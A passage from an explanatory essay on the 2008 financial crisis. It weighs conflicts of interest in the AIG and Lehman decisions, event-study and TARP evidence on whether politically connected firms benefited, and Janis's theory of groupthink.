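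Friedman resigned three days after the Journal's article. In his letter, reprinted in CNNMoney's *Stephen Friedman's resignation letter* (2009), he wrote that he had stayed on to provide continuity and had complied with the rules. International Business Times reported that Baxter agreed the purchases "did not violate any Federal Reserve statute, rule or policy". Baxter was not a neutral judge, since he had told Friedman that the rules were suspended.

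This was a real conflict of interest. For more than three months Friedman, the chairman of the New York Fed, held shares that the rules for his seat prohibited, and he had no waiver. In that time Maiden Lane III paid Goldman $5.6 billion. But GAO found no evidence that Reserve Bank directors helped to authorize the emergency programs, set their terms or approve borrowers. The Board in Washington handled Goldman's application to become a bank holding company because Friedman sat on the boards of both Goldman and the New York Fed. A Reserve Bank chairman has more say over the choice of the bank's president. William Dudley, who succeeded Geithner, already worked at the New York Fed and had earlier been Goldman's chief US economist, but he was appointed after the main decisions on AIG.

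### Bank executives on the New York Fed's board

Chief executives Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, Richard Fuld of Lehman and Jeffrey Immelt of General Electric were also directors of the New York Fed. GAO counted at least 18 current and former directors, from nine of the twelve Reserve Banks, whose firms used at least one emergency program. General Electric received $16 billion from a program that bought companies' short-term debt, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The New York Fed had consulted General Electric when it designed that program.

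A federal criminal law bars Reserve Bank directors from taking part "personally and substantially", in their official role, in matters that affect their own finances. General Electric's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, sat on the New York Fed's board when it consulted the company. New York Fed officials told GAO that the law did not apply because General Electric gave its views as one of the largest issuers of commercial paper. They said they would have consulted the company regardless of who sat on their board.

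GAO read the minutes of all twelve boards and interviewed directors at each bank. It found that the boards generally discussed the emergency programs only after the public announcements. Firms with a director on a board borrowed on the same terms as other firms, and GAO found no systematic bias toward particular borrowers. This is strong evidence about the broad programs, which had published rules, but weaker evidence about a rescue tailored to one firm, because minutes would not record a private phone call.

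Directors did not especially need a board seat to reach New York Fed officials. GAO notes that nothing stopped them from talking to New York Fed staff as heads of their own companies, and Dimon would have had Geithner's attention in September 2008 even without his seat. Fuld's seat did not save Lehman. As the firm weakened, a New York Fed official met with Geithner and Friedman about its condition and concluded that the New York Fed's reputation was at risk whatever it did. If Fuld resigned publicly, he might hasten Lehman's collapse, and if he only stayed away from meetings, the conflict might still look bad. Fuld left the board before the bankruptcy.

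Influence through Geithner's job is harder to rule out. Reserve Bank directors evaluated him as the bank's president and helped set his salary, so he was negotiating with people who were partly his employers. GAO said this arrangement created the appearance of a conflict, but it did not link the arrangement to any particular loan.

### The banks, lawyers and advisers who worked on AIG

The most important ties in the AIG rescue were those of the firms that officials brought in to help. The Congressional Oversight Panel says that JPMorgan and Goldman had "severe conflicts of interest" when Geithner asked them to organize a private loan, because they would be among the largest beneficiaries of a public one. A bank in that position might prefer the private effort to fail.

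The two banks were chosen for an ordinary reason. Wheeler (2015), ruling on a lawsuit by AIG's shareholders in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA*, found that AIG's own chief executive had recommended them because they knew the company best. JPMorgan had been advising AIG since August. Its lead banker on the loan, James Lee, testified that the attempt to arrange it failed because AIG seemed to need tens of billions of dollars more than it was worth. Geithner had also told the bankers that the government would not help. If they believed him, they had good reason to make the loan work, because otherwise AIG would go bankrupt, which would hurt them too.

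There is little sign that the two banks sabotaged the private loan. The Congressional Oversight Panel's criticism that officials asked too few firms is stronger. Some other banks had plenty of cash, and AIG's largest trading partners were European banks with strong reasons to prevent its collapse. Nobody knows whether a larger group would have succeeded, and the Panel accepts that a private rescue may have been impossible.

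For its public loan to AIG, the New York Fed adopted the terms that the two banks had drafted. AIG's directors had heard during the private talks that the banks expected part of their payment in AIG stock. AIG therefore got its public loan at a price that private bankers had worked out for a loan of their own.

The New York Fed took over the banks' lawyers, Davis Polk & Wardwell, along with their terms. According to the Panel, the firm switched clients within minutes of the private effort's collapse. This saved time because the lawyers already knew the documents, and the banks and the New York Fed wanted similar protections as prospective lenders to AIG. But their interests differed on whether AIG's trading partners should accept losses, and a firm that had just represented Wall Street banks was a poor choice to advise on that question. The government told the Panel that it needed people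 who already knew AIG. There is no evidence that Davis Polk advised against asking the banks for concessions.

Morgan Stanley also had several roles. It took part in Monday's talks about a private loan and appeared on the government's list of firms with large exposures to AIG. Within days its bankers were advising the New York Fed on AIG.

The New York Fed also hired BlackRock, a large asset manager, without competitive bidding. BlackRock helped design Maiden Lane III and then managed its securities. It also invested for other clients, who could have profited from knowing what the New York Fed planned to buy or sell. In its 2011 review of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, GAO found that the New York Fed managed such conflicts through contract clauses and checks that vendors followed them. The New York Fed had no written guidance on which protections a contract should include. BlackRock's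 analysis clearly influenced the design of the deal, but GAO criticized the safeguards, not BlackRock's conduct.

GAO found that the New York Fed's rules for its own employees did not specifically forbid them to own shares in some of the non-bank companies that received emergency help. The New York Fed relied instead on the criminal law, which GAO thought might not be enough to prevent the appearance of a conflict.

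### Why AIG paid more than the banks

If insiders did get better treatment, it should show in the terms. The terms differed a great deal:

| | AIG, September 2008 | Nine large financial firms, October 2008 | Citigroup's second rescue, November 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | $85 billion loan | $125 billion of capital | $20 billion of capital, plus shared losses on up to $306 billion of assets |
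| Yearly cost | About 12 percent, plus fees | 5 percent for five years, then 9 percent | 8 percent on the capital |
| Government's stake | 79.9 percent | Warrants (rights to buy shares) worth 15 percent of the investment | Warrants for a small stake |
| Chief executive | Replaced | No change required | No change required |

The public charged the banks less than AIG even though it took more risk with them. AIG's loan was secured by its assets, while the banks' capital came as preferred stock, which ranks behind all of a company's debts.

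Wheeler makes a similar comparison with loans, finding that Citibank and Morgan Stanley could borrow at 3.25 to 3.5 percent while AIG paid 12 percent. That comparison is less fair, because much of the Federal Reserve's lending to investment banks was overnight and against securities, while AIG's loan was for two years and its collateral was hard to value.

Officials had reasons for treating AIG harshly. They worried about moral hazard, the danger that firms will take more risks if they expect a cheap rescue. AIG also needed an enormous sum at once and had no other lender. In the October program, by contrast, officials wanted healthy banks to join so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak, and no healthy bank would have given up 80 percent of its shares. Officials also cut AIG's interest rate by 5.5 percentage points that November.

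Citigroup is a difficult case for the argument that AIG got harsher terms because it was failing, since Citigroup was not healthy either. The Treasury later said it had feared that Citigroup would be unable to raise enough money over the following days, and AIG had been in much the same trouble. Yet Citigroup's shareholders kept most of the company at first. Their stake shrank in 2009, when the Treasury exchanged $25 billion of its Citigroup preferred stock for 7.7 billion common shares, but they still did better than AIG's shareholders. At the Congressional Oversight Panel's 2010 hearing, *TARP and Other Government Assistance for AIG*, the Panel's deputy chair, Damon Silvers, called it a "continuing puzzlement" that AIG's terms had not become the model for later rescues. The Panel also noted that the Treasury had created a program for failing institutions and used it only for AIG, as if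 it did not want to call a large bank failing.

Favoritism toward banks would explain this difference, but so would fear of a wider panic. By November investors were wondering which bank would be next, and wiping out Citigroup's shareholders might have led other banks' shareholders to sell. Congress had also given the Treasury money to invest by then, which it did not have in September. Comparing only two firms cannot separate these explanations, so economists have looked at the stock prices of many firms with and without ties to officials.

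### The shareholders' lawsuit

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011. Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005, controlled Starr. Starr argued that the Federal Reserve had no right to take AIG's stock in return for a loan. Nearly 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. The trial lasted 37 days, and Paulson, Geithner and Bernanke all testified.

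In June 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had broken the law in rescuing AIG. He found that Section 13(3) let the Fed set an interest rate and demand collateral, but not acquire a borrower's stock or run its business. The Fed had never before taken stock for such a loan. The day after the rescue, a Davis Polk lawyer had written that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". Wheeler also noted that the Board had approved warrants, which would carry no votes until exercised. The September 22 agreement instead gave the government voting preferred stock.

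Wheeler awarded no damages. He reasoned that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything, so they were better off with 20 percent of a surviving company. He was uneasy about this result because it meant the government could impose almost any terms on a company it saved from bankruptcy and never have to pay damages. Brookings called the ruling the first decisive court rebuke of a government response to the crisis, but expected it to have little effect.

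Two years later an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, Chief Judge Prost (2017) held that any claim over the stock belonged to AIG, so its shareholders could not bring it. AIG's board had already declined to sue. The appeals court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve could lawfully take the stock, and in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Wheeler's legal conclusion therefore has no force, but his account of the facts is still useful evidence.

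That account supports the charge of unequal treatment better than the charge of favoritism. Wheeler wrote that the harshness toward AIG "had no legitimate purpose" and that the government used AIG to make sure other institutions got their money, but he did not find that officials had acted to help their friends. If bankers had captured the process, one would expect a rescue that punished a firm's owners and paid its creditors in full. A central bank would choose the same terms if it wanted to stop a panic while discouraging recklessness, because losses to creditors spread to other firms much faster than losses to shareholders.

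### Why Lehman got no loan

The largest difference in treatment was between AIG, which was rescued, and Lehman, which was not. Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson have long said that they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked collateral. They add that without a buyer, a loan would only have let some creditors get their money out before the firm failed anyway.

Laurence Ball, the economist who estimated that Lehman had more than enough collateral, thinks the legal explanation came later. On September 23, 2008, Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure, which sounded as if officials had chosen to let it fail. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he regretted not being more straightforward, because he had given the mistaken impression that the Federal Reserve could have done something.

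Ball also compares Lehman with its rivals. On Sunday, September 14, the Federal Reserve widened the range of collateral that investment banks could use for overnight loans, but it limited Lehman to the collateral the firm had been using on Friday. A week later, the Fed agreed to lend to the London businesses of Goldman, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Ball argues that similar help could have kept Lehman open long enough to find a buyer or wind down in an orderly way.

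His argument that a loan would have been legal is persuasive, because the law left so much to the New York Fed's judgment. His argument that it would also have worked is less certain, because Lehman's property holdings were worth less than it claimed and nobody can know how quickly its remaining lenders would have pulled out.

Ball thinks that Paulson gave in to political pressure, not that officials sacrificed Lehman to help Goldman. After the Bear Stearns rescue, both parties had attacked Paulson for bailing out Wall Street, and he complained that people were calling him "Mr. Bailout". Ball adds that officials underestimated the damage a bankruptcy would do. This explanation fits their decision to rescue AIG two days later, after they had seen how markets reacted. It also fits the evidence better than a plot to remove a competitor, because Goldman itself was in serious danger within days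 of Lehman's collapse. Bernanke testified in the Starr case that twelve of the thirteen most important financial institutions had failed or were at risk of failing.

### Which ties affected a decision?

The Congressional Oversight Panel made the widest search for favoritism in the AIG rescue. Its staff reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages and found no evidence of a concerted effort to help friends or former colleagues. But the search had a large gap because Treasury officials from the Bush administration refused to speak to the Panel. As a result, Paulson's role, including his calls with Blankfein, remains less thoroughly examined than Geithner's.

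The Panel did find it "indisputable" that friends and former colleagues of the people in charge were among the many who benefited. It criticized officials for treating conflicts of interest as a detail that could wait until the financial system was safe. Baxter told the Panel that the New York Fed should be more careful next time about how its actions look, but he maintained that the problem was "the perception, not the actuality".

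For most of the individuals, the evidence supports Baxter. No document or witness connects Friedman's shares, Dimon's seat on the board or Paulson's years at Goldman to a better deal for any firm. Baxter's answer is less convincing for the firms that officials hired. JPMorgan and Goldman drafted terms that the New York Fed then imposed on AIG, their lawyers went on to represent the New York Fed, and BlackRock helped choose the design under which the banks were paid in full. Nobody has shown that these firms used their position to help themselves, but officials made it hard to tell by taking so much of their advice from firms with money at stake.

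## Did firms with connections to officials do better?

Economists have compared hundreds of firms, not just pairs such as AIG and Citigroup. Some studied how share prices moved when an official with many contacts in finance was about to gain power. Others studied which banks received TARP money. The TARP studies are more direct evidence on favoritism because they examine what officials did, whereas share prices reflect only what investors expected officials to do.

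### How an event study works

An event study measures how much a piece of news changed the price of a company's shares. Shares also move with the whole market, so economists first estimate what the shares would have returned that day without the news. They subtract this from the actual return, and the remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Beta (β) is how sensitive the shares are to the market, so shares with a beta of 1.4 tend to rise by 1.4 percent when the market rises by 1 percent. Alpha (α) is their average return on a day when the market does not move. Economists estimate both from trading before the event, often over about a year.

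Suppose a hypothetical bank has an alpha of 0.1 percent and a beta of 1.4, and news about the next Treasury Secretary breaks on a day when the market rises 5 percent. The formula predicts a return of 0.1 + 1.4 × 5 = 7.1 percent. The bank's shares rise 10 percent, so the abnormal return is 2.9 percent. The next day the market falls 2 percent, and the shares fall 2.2 percent instead of the predicted 2.7 percent, an abnormal return of 0.5 percent. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is 3.4 percent. If similar banks without ties to the new Secretary had a cumulative abnormal return of 1 percent, investors seem to have valued the ties at 2.4 percent of the bank's share price.

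An error in beta can create a false abnormal gain. If the crisis had raised the invented bank's true beta to 1.8, the correct prediction for the first day would have been 9.1 percent, and the abnormal return only 0.9 percent. The same error would hardly matter on a day when the market rose 0.2 percent, but very few days in November 2008 were that quiet.

### The Geithner nomination

At about 3 p.m. on Friday, November 21, 2008, news leaked that President-elect Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner as Treasury Secretary. Obama made it official on Monday. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, studied how investors in 603 listed financial firms reacted. They measured a firm's ties to Geithner in three ways:

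- **Meetings.** They searched Geithner's calendar from January 2007 to January 2009 for meetings with the firm's executives. Moody's had two.
- **Personal ties.** They looked for people at the firm who sat on a board with Geithner or had a similar link to him. American Express counted because its chief executive, Kenneth Chenault, was a fellow director of a nonprofit foundation.
- **Location.** They assumed that the president of the New York Fed would know more people at firms with headquarters in New York City.

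The table shows how much connected firms outperformed the others from the last hour of that Friday to December 8, ten trading days later. It leaves out firms whose shares usually moved closely with Citigroup's.

| Type of tie | Connected firms in the full sample | Connected firms after exclusions | Lead in actual returns (points) | Lead in abnormal returns (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 25 | 15 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
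| Personal ties | 21 | 9 | 46.3 | 15.8 |
| New York headquarters | 45 | 38 | 29.9 | 11.0 |

The actual returns overstate the effect, because the market rallied over those days and connected firms tended to rise more than others in a rally. Adjusting for this sensitivity to the market (beta) removes more than half of their lead.

Firms can differ in ways that beta does not capture, so Acemoglu and colleagues also used synthetic matching. For each connected firm, they built a mix of unconnected firms whose combined returns had tracked that firm's returns over about a year. Wells Fargo, for example, made up 30 percent of the mix for Bank of America. By this method, firms that had met with Geithner gained 6.0 percent by Monday's close and 12.4 percent after ten trading days. Their published version (2016) gives the same figures, rounded to 6 and 12 percent.

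They repeated the calculation with 5,000 random groups of unconnected firms to see whether chance could produce a gap that large. For 95 percent of these groups, the ten-day gap fell between −11.0 and +7.9 percent, so a gap of 12.4 percent would be unusual by chance. The other ties gave weaker results. Over the first two days, firms with personal ties gained 3.2 percent, which is within the range of chance, and New York firms gained 0.9 percent.

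Among the 27 firms with usable data on credit default swaps, each additional meeting with Geithner was associated with a 1.4 percent fall in the cost of insuring the firm's debt on the Monday. Investors apparently expected the nomination to make connected firms less likely to default, which would help their creditors as well as their shareholders.

Geithner's nomination ran into trouble on January 13, 2009, when the Senate Finance Committee disclosed that he had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes while he worked at the International Monetary Fund. Over the next four trading days, firms that had met with him fell 7.9 points behind the others. They recovered some ground on January 21, when the Wall Street Journal predicted that the Senate would confirm him. One would expect this pattern if the ties were valuable, but the evidence is weaker than for November because the 7.9 points are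 actual returns, the results for the other two kinds of tie were not statistically significant, and the government rescued Bank of America during the same week.

### How solid is the result?

The government rescued Citigroup on Sunday, November 23, between the leak and the announcement, which is the main complication for the study. Citigroup had more ties to Geithner than any other firm, with 34 meetings and nine personal links. Monday's gains could reflect relief about Citigroup and similar banks, so Acemoglu and colleagues excluded the tenth of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's since Lehman failed. They also checked the Bank of America rescue, which had a similar design, and found no significant gain for connected firms.

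These checks help, but the evidence is weakest for the last hour of Friday, the only trading that the Citigroup rescue could not have affected. Synthetic matching shows a gain of just 0.5 percent for that hour, which could easily be chance. An hour may have been too short for investors to absorb a leak, and some doubt about the nomination remained until Monday.

The main estimates exclude the Citigroup-like firms and firms without the required accounting data, which leaves only 12 firms with meetings, 8 with personal ties and 34 in New York. The three firms that had met with Geithner more than twice gained 15.3 percent in two days, compared with 3.4 percent for the other nine with meetings. Stronger ties seem to have been worth more, but three firms provide little evidence. Some of the two-day results from ordinary regressions also lose their statistical significance without the investment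 company Blackstone, although the synthetic matching results do not. Blackstone's co-founder had chaired the New York Fed's board when the bank chose Geithner as president.

Connected firms were also much bigger. Even after the exclusions, the typical firm that had met with Geithner had almost nine times the assets of the typical firm that had not. The regressions control for size, profitability and debt, but these controls work poorly when few small firms have ties and few large ones lack them. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the test among the largest tenth of firms. Firms with personal ties still had higher returns over two and ten days, but the number of meetings was almost unrelated to returns.

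Using meetings to measure connections is also a problem, because the president of the New York Fed would naturally meet more often with troubled firms during a crisis, and those firms might gain from any competent appointment. When the researchers counted only meetings in 2007, before the worst of the crisis, connections were still associated with a gain over two days but not over ten.

### Why ties to Geithner might have mattered only in November

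Acemoglu and colleagues found that connected firms' shares did not jump during earlier government rescue efforts, when JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns, the Federal Reserve lent to AIG, Congress debated TARP, and the Treasury announced its first investments in banks. This makes it less likely that their November gain reflects a general sensitivity to bailouts.

The same result raises a question about the value of knowing Geithner, because he was already one of the most powerful people in the crisis in September. The researchers reply that as president of the New York Fed he worked under the supervision of the Board in Washington. That is a good answer for Bear Stearns but a weaker one for AIG, since the New York Fed drew up the AIG loan that the Board approved. Investors may not have known in September how involved he was in that loan.

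Other appointments loosely fit the idea that ties are worth more in a crisis. When President Bush nominated Henry Paulson in May 2006, during a boom, Goldman Sachs shares fell 2.0 percent that day while the market fell 1.6 percent. Goldman was the only firm to which the researchers could link Paulson, so this is a single observation.

Better evidence comes from firms with ties to Vice President Dick Cheney. Fisman and colleagues (2012), quoted by Acemoglu and colleagues, studied how these firms' shares reacted to his heart attacks, the disputed 2000 election and news about the Iraq war. They found, with a precise estimate, that the ties were worth nothing. They concluded that American institutions are effective at stopping officials from rewarding their friends.

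The two findings are compatible if a Treasury Secretary in late 2008 had far more freedom than a vice president in normal times. Congress had just given the Treasury $700 billion with few instructions. But the Cheney and Geithner studies differ in many other ways, including the industry and the number of events. The evidence on Cheney's ties comes from several events over several years, while the evidence on Geithner's comes almost entirely from two weeks of volatile trading.

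### What later researchers made of the same data

Economists have since used the Geithner data to test new statistical methods, and they disagree about the answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) raise the most serious challenge in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*. They found that connected firms had an average beta (sensitivity to market movements) of 1.43, against 0.83 for other financial firms. The market rose about 6.5 percent on the Monday of the announcement, so this difference alone would have put connected firms about 3.9 percentage points ahead that day.

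Acemoglu and colleagues had already adjusted for beta, however, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu's estimates resemble theirs when the comparison firms are also financial firms. For firms with meetings, the gain was 1.2 to 1.8 percent a day across three matching methods, or about 13 to 20 percent over the eleven days. (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu call these figures cumulative, but the figures match the average daily differences in the original data.) The gain shrank only when they drew the comparison firms from all companies on the main US exchanges. It was then 0.1 to 0.9 percent a day, and none of the three estimates was statistically significant.

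Their preferred explanation is that a larger pool of companies provides better matches for the connected firms. This is reasonable, but beta cannot account for much of the change, because the comparison group's beta in their standard matching method was 1.33 with financial firms alone and 1.38 with all companies. Some other trait must explain why the gain largely disappeared. They also accept that financial firms may be the better comparison if something was moving financial shares in particular, as a weekend rescue of Citigroup could well have done.

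The estimates close to zero are also very imprecise. The lowest, 0.1 percent a day, adds up to a gain of about 1 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points either way, so it is consistent with both no effect and the original 12 percent.

*Bayesian Propensity Score-Augmented Latent Factor Models for Causal Inference* (Liu, 2026) compares 53 firms that had any of the three ties with 483 that had none. Its model also estimates how likely each firm was to have ties, so that it can compare similar firms. The results are close to those of an older model, except that the range of plausible effects for the day of the leak now includes zero.

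*Distributional Counterfactual Analysis in High-Dimensional Setup* (2022) reports separate tests for 22 connected firms. About half had share price moves that their past behavior could not explain, whereas chance would produce about one such case. The median gain was about 3 percent on the Friday, 1 percent on the Monday, and close to zero after that. The paper also cites two other reanalyses that found average gains of 6.1 percent and 8 to 9 percent on the first full day.

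These tests have their own weakness. They compare returns in late November with a calmer period that ended a month before, and in a panic many shares move in ways that their past returns don't predict. The 22 firms also include Citigroup and others like it. Still, the median suggests that a few very large gains pulled up the average, and that a typical connected firm gained less than the well-known 12 percent.

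Taken together, the studies indicate that connected firms probably gained, at least compared with other financial firms. The studies do not support an exact figure.

### Corruption, cultural capture or familiar faces

Why would investors have expected Geithner's contacts to do well? Acemoglu and colleagues consider three explanations.

One possible explanation is corruption, which is often the natural reading of such results in countries with weak institutions. An earlier study of Indonesia, for example, found that ties to President Suharto accounted for about 23 percent of connected firms' value on average. The researchers reject this explanation for Geithner. He had never run for office, so he had no campaign donors to repay, and he could have taken a lucrative job in finance long before. Even Sheila Bair and Neil Barofsky, who were very critical of him, do not suggest in their memoirs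 that he was corrupt.

Another possible explanation is cultural capture, in which officials come to see the world as the industry they oversee does, without any bribe or promise. After five years at the New York Fed, Geithner might sincerely have believed that the economy could recover only if the government rescued the big banks on generous terms. The researchers think this may well have been true, but argue that it cannot explain their results. An official with Wall Street's outlook would help large Wall Street banks in general and have no reason to prefer the ones he had met over others of similar size.

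They favor the third explanation, that officials in a crisis rely on people they already know. A Treasury Secretary who must act within days will call executives he trusts and hire people he has worked with. Those people may give honest advice and still see the problem from their own firm's point of view. Congress, the press and slower procedures limit their influence in normal times, but these checks are weaker in a crisis. On this account, a firm can benefit from its ties even if nobody intends to favor it.

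Geithner's later appointments are consistent with this. His chief of staff, Mark Patterson, had lobbied for Goldman Sachs, and one of his senior advisers, Lee Sachs, had worked at Bear Stearns. Barofsky wrote that a program to buy troubled assets "had been designed by Wall Street, for Wall Street", with input from BlackRock and two other investment firms.

The researchers make a strong case against corruption as an explanation, but their case against cultural capture is weaker than they suggest. It depends on comparing connected firms with otherwise identical unconnected ones, and hardly any unconnected firms were as large as Citigroup or Goldman. An official can also absorb the outlook of the particular firms he deals with. If Geithner learned how banking worked mainly from a dozen executives, he might favor policies that suited their kind of business without calling any of them for advice.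 This would raise the value of the same firms as reliance on familiar people would, so share prices cannot be used to tell the two apart.

### Were the investors right?

A rise in share prices shows that investors expected a benefit, but they could have been wrong. They may have believed the popular story about Wall Street's influence and bid up the shares of firms that then received no special treatment. In a VoxEU summary of their work, the researchers said the study did not suggest anything improper or illegal. They called for further research on which firms received what kind of advantage while Geithner was at the Treasury.

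The limited evidence from Geithner's time in office is mixed. His new program for investing in banks was not clearly more generous than Paulson's. When the Treasury announced another rescue of Citigroup in February 2009, the bank's shares fell, presumably because investors had hoped for better terms.

The bank stress tests that spring left more room for favoritism. Regulators estimated how much capital each of 19 large institutions would need in a severe recession, and found that ten needed more. At least four banks negotiated over their results before publication, and according to the Wall Street Journal the Federal Reserve significantly reduced some of the estimated shortfalls. Three of them, Citigroup, Bank of America and PNC, had ties to Geithner. But nobody has shown favoritism by showing that banks with closer ties won larger reductions.

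### Which banks received TARP money?

TARP offers a more direct test, because hundreds of banks sought money from the same program. In October 2008, the Treasury set aside $250 billion to invest in banks, and all but the first nine recipients had to apply. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the public knew little about how officials reviewed applications or what criteria they used. The decisions could determine whether a bank survived. National City, a large Ohio bank, sold itself to PNC, a competitor that did receive TARP money, after learning that its own application might not be approved.

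Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *The politics of government investment*, collected data on individual banks' applications, so they could study separately which banks applied, which applicants the government funded, and how the investments turned out. A list of recipients alone cannot show whether connected banks won approval more often or just applied more often. The study covers passive ties, such as a bank's location in a particular politician's district, and active ones, such as lobbying, campaign contributions and directors with political connections.

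Duchin and Sosyura found that connected firms were more likely to get TARP funding than others with similar characteristics. An earlier version of their study, *TARP Investments* (2010), reports that banks were more likely to receive money if they had a connection to members of Congress on the finance committees or a seat on the board of a Federal Reserve Bank. The amounts banks received also rose with their spending on lobbying and political contributions.

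Duchin and Sosyura found that investments in connected banks did worse than the rest, and that ties helped most when a bank was in poor financial shape. Both results point toward favoritism rather than better information. Regulators may know more about a bank whose chief executive sits on a Reserve Bank's board, and so feel safer approving it. Connected banks might also have been sounder in ways that the researchers could not measure. But if these reasons explained the banks' advantage, the investments in them should have done at least as well as the rest.

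Officials might have chosen to help weak banks because their failure would hurt the economy, which would explain the poor results. But the Treasury presented the program as an investment in healthy banks. Such a policy also would not explain why weak banks with connections did better than weak banks without them, unless the connected banks were also more important to their local economies.

Blau, Brough and Thomas (2013), in *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks*, also found that banks that lobbied or had political connections were more likely to get TARP funds. Lobbying is harder to interpret than a director's previous job, because a bank that badly needs help has more reason to lobby for it.

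Li (2013) examined whether TARP money led banks to lend more. This is hard to measure because banks that received money may have had more customers asking for loans anyway. Li therefore used banks' political and regulatory connections, which should not have affected customers' demand for loans but significantly raised a bank's chance of getting TARP funds, in line with what Duchin and Sosyura found. As a check, Li looked at the years before TARP and found that connected banks' lending had grown no faster than other banks'.

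The result for board seats is consistent with GAO's finding that directors' firms got no better terms from the Federal Reserve's broad lending programs. Those programs were open to any firm that met the published conditions, but TARP required a separate decision on each bank, which left more room for connections to matter.

Unlike the evidence about Geithner's friends, much of the TARP evidence concerns Congress. Its finance committees oversee the bank regulators, who may have wanted to avoid angering a committee member by rejecting a bank from the member's home area. Such ordinary political pressure can exist even when officials and bankers do not know one another, and consulting a wider circle of experts would not remove it. Only the board seats resemble the insider network that handled Lehman and AIG, and it is unclear whether personal trust, better information or the prestige of the position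 helped those banks.

Li found that the program's investments significantly increased bank lending during the crisis, even though politics had influenced which banks received them. But the favoritism hurt unconnected banks that might have used the money better, as well as taxpayers, whose investments in connected banks earned less.

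## Do close-knit groups make worse decisions?

Even officials who favor no one can decide badly if they all think alike. The best-known theory of how this happens is groupthink, proposed by the Yale psychologist Irving Janis. He argued that a cohesive group's desire for agreement keeps it from properly weighing alternatives. People have since blamed groupthink for many kinds of failures, including the Federal Reserve's before the 2008 crisis. Researchers who tested the theory found some support for parts of it, but little for its central claim that cohesion causes bad decisions.

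### Janis's theory

Janis wrote *Groupthink*, a 1971 essay that he expanded into books in 1972 and 1982, to explain how intelligent people come to approve foolish plans. His main example was the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers approved a CIA plan to land a small force of Cuban exiles in Cuba, and Fidel Castro's army defeated the exiles within three days.

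Janis thought that groupthink could occur only in a group that was at least moderately cohesive, meaning that its members valued one another and wanted to belong. But he did not think cohesion was enough. According to Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, the 1982 book added two kinds of condition that make groupthink likely:

- The group has a faulty structure. It has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a favorite option, it has no methodical way of deciding, and its members share a background and an ideology.
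- The group is under stress. It faces a serious threat and sees little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or its members have lost confidence because of recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

Janis argued that members of a close-knit group keep up one another's confidence under stress by agreeing. They want to avoid disunity, he wrote, and so come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. He did not think fear kept them silent, because people who feel accepted by a group are less afraid of being punished for speaking out.

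He listed eight symptoms:

| Symptom | An example from Janis |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed that they could hide the American role in the invasion, even after news of the plan began to leak. |
| Explaining away warnings | President Lyndon Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. Asked what would happen if it did not, they said that four more weeks would do it. |
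| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at a meeting, and Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions. |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers assumed that Castro's air force and army were weak, and none of them questioned the CIA about it. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt immediately. When he polled the group, he skipped Arthur Schlesinger, a known skeptic. |
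| Self-censorship | Schlesinger objected strongly in a memo but said little in the meetings. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defense had very different assumptions about the plan, which they never compared. |
| "Mindguards" who keep out bad news | Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger to stop pressing his objections. |

According to the theory, a group with these symptoms makes seven mistakes. It considers too few options (often only two) and does not think through its goals. It does not re-examine its favorite option when new risks appear, or reconsider options it has rejected. It looks for little information, prefers facts that support its plan, and does not prepare for setbacks.

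Janis's main success story was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when mostly the same advisers had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. They chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis credited the way Kennedy had changed the group's procedures. From this case and the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, he drew nine recommendations:

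1. The leader asks every member to voice doubts, and accepts criticism of his own ideas.
2. Leaders do not state a preference at the start.
3. Several groups under different leaders work on the same question.
4. Members discuss the options with trusted colleagues outside the group and report back.
5. Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the members.
6. At least one member plays devil's advocate, arguing against the majority.
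7. The group studies a rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
8. The group sometimes splits into subgroups that meet separately.
9. After reaching a tentative agreement, the group meets again to air any remaining doubts.

Janis admitted that open debate could take too long in a fast-moving crisis and that outside groups might leak information. Officials in 2008 gave the same reasons, speed and secrecy, for consulting so few people. Janis also cautioned that his remedies were hypothetical, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*.

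### The problem of hindsight

Janis chose most of his cases because they had ended in disaster, and then looked for groupthink in them. Aldag and Fuller point out that people who know a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the group's process was bad. They add that a study of failures alone cannot show what caused them, since successful groups may have behaved the same way. Janis also included two successes, but he knew their outcomes too.

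As Esser (1998) explains in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, the psychologist Clark McCauley (1989) divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley considered groupthink, and only then carefully debated what form it should take.

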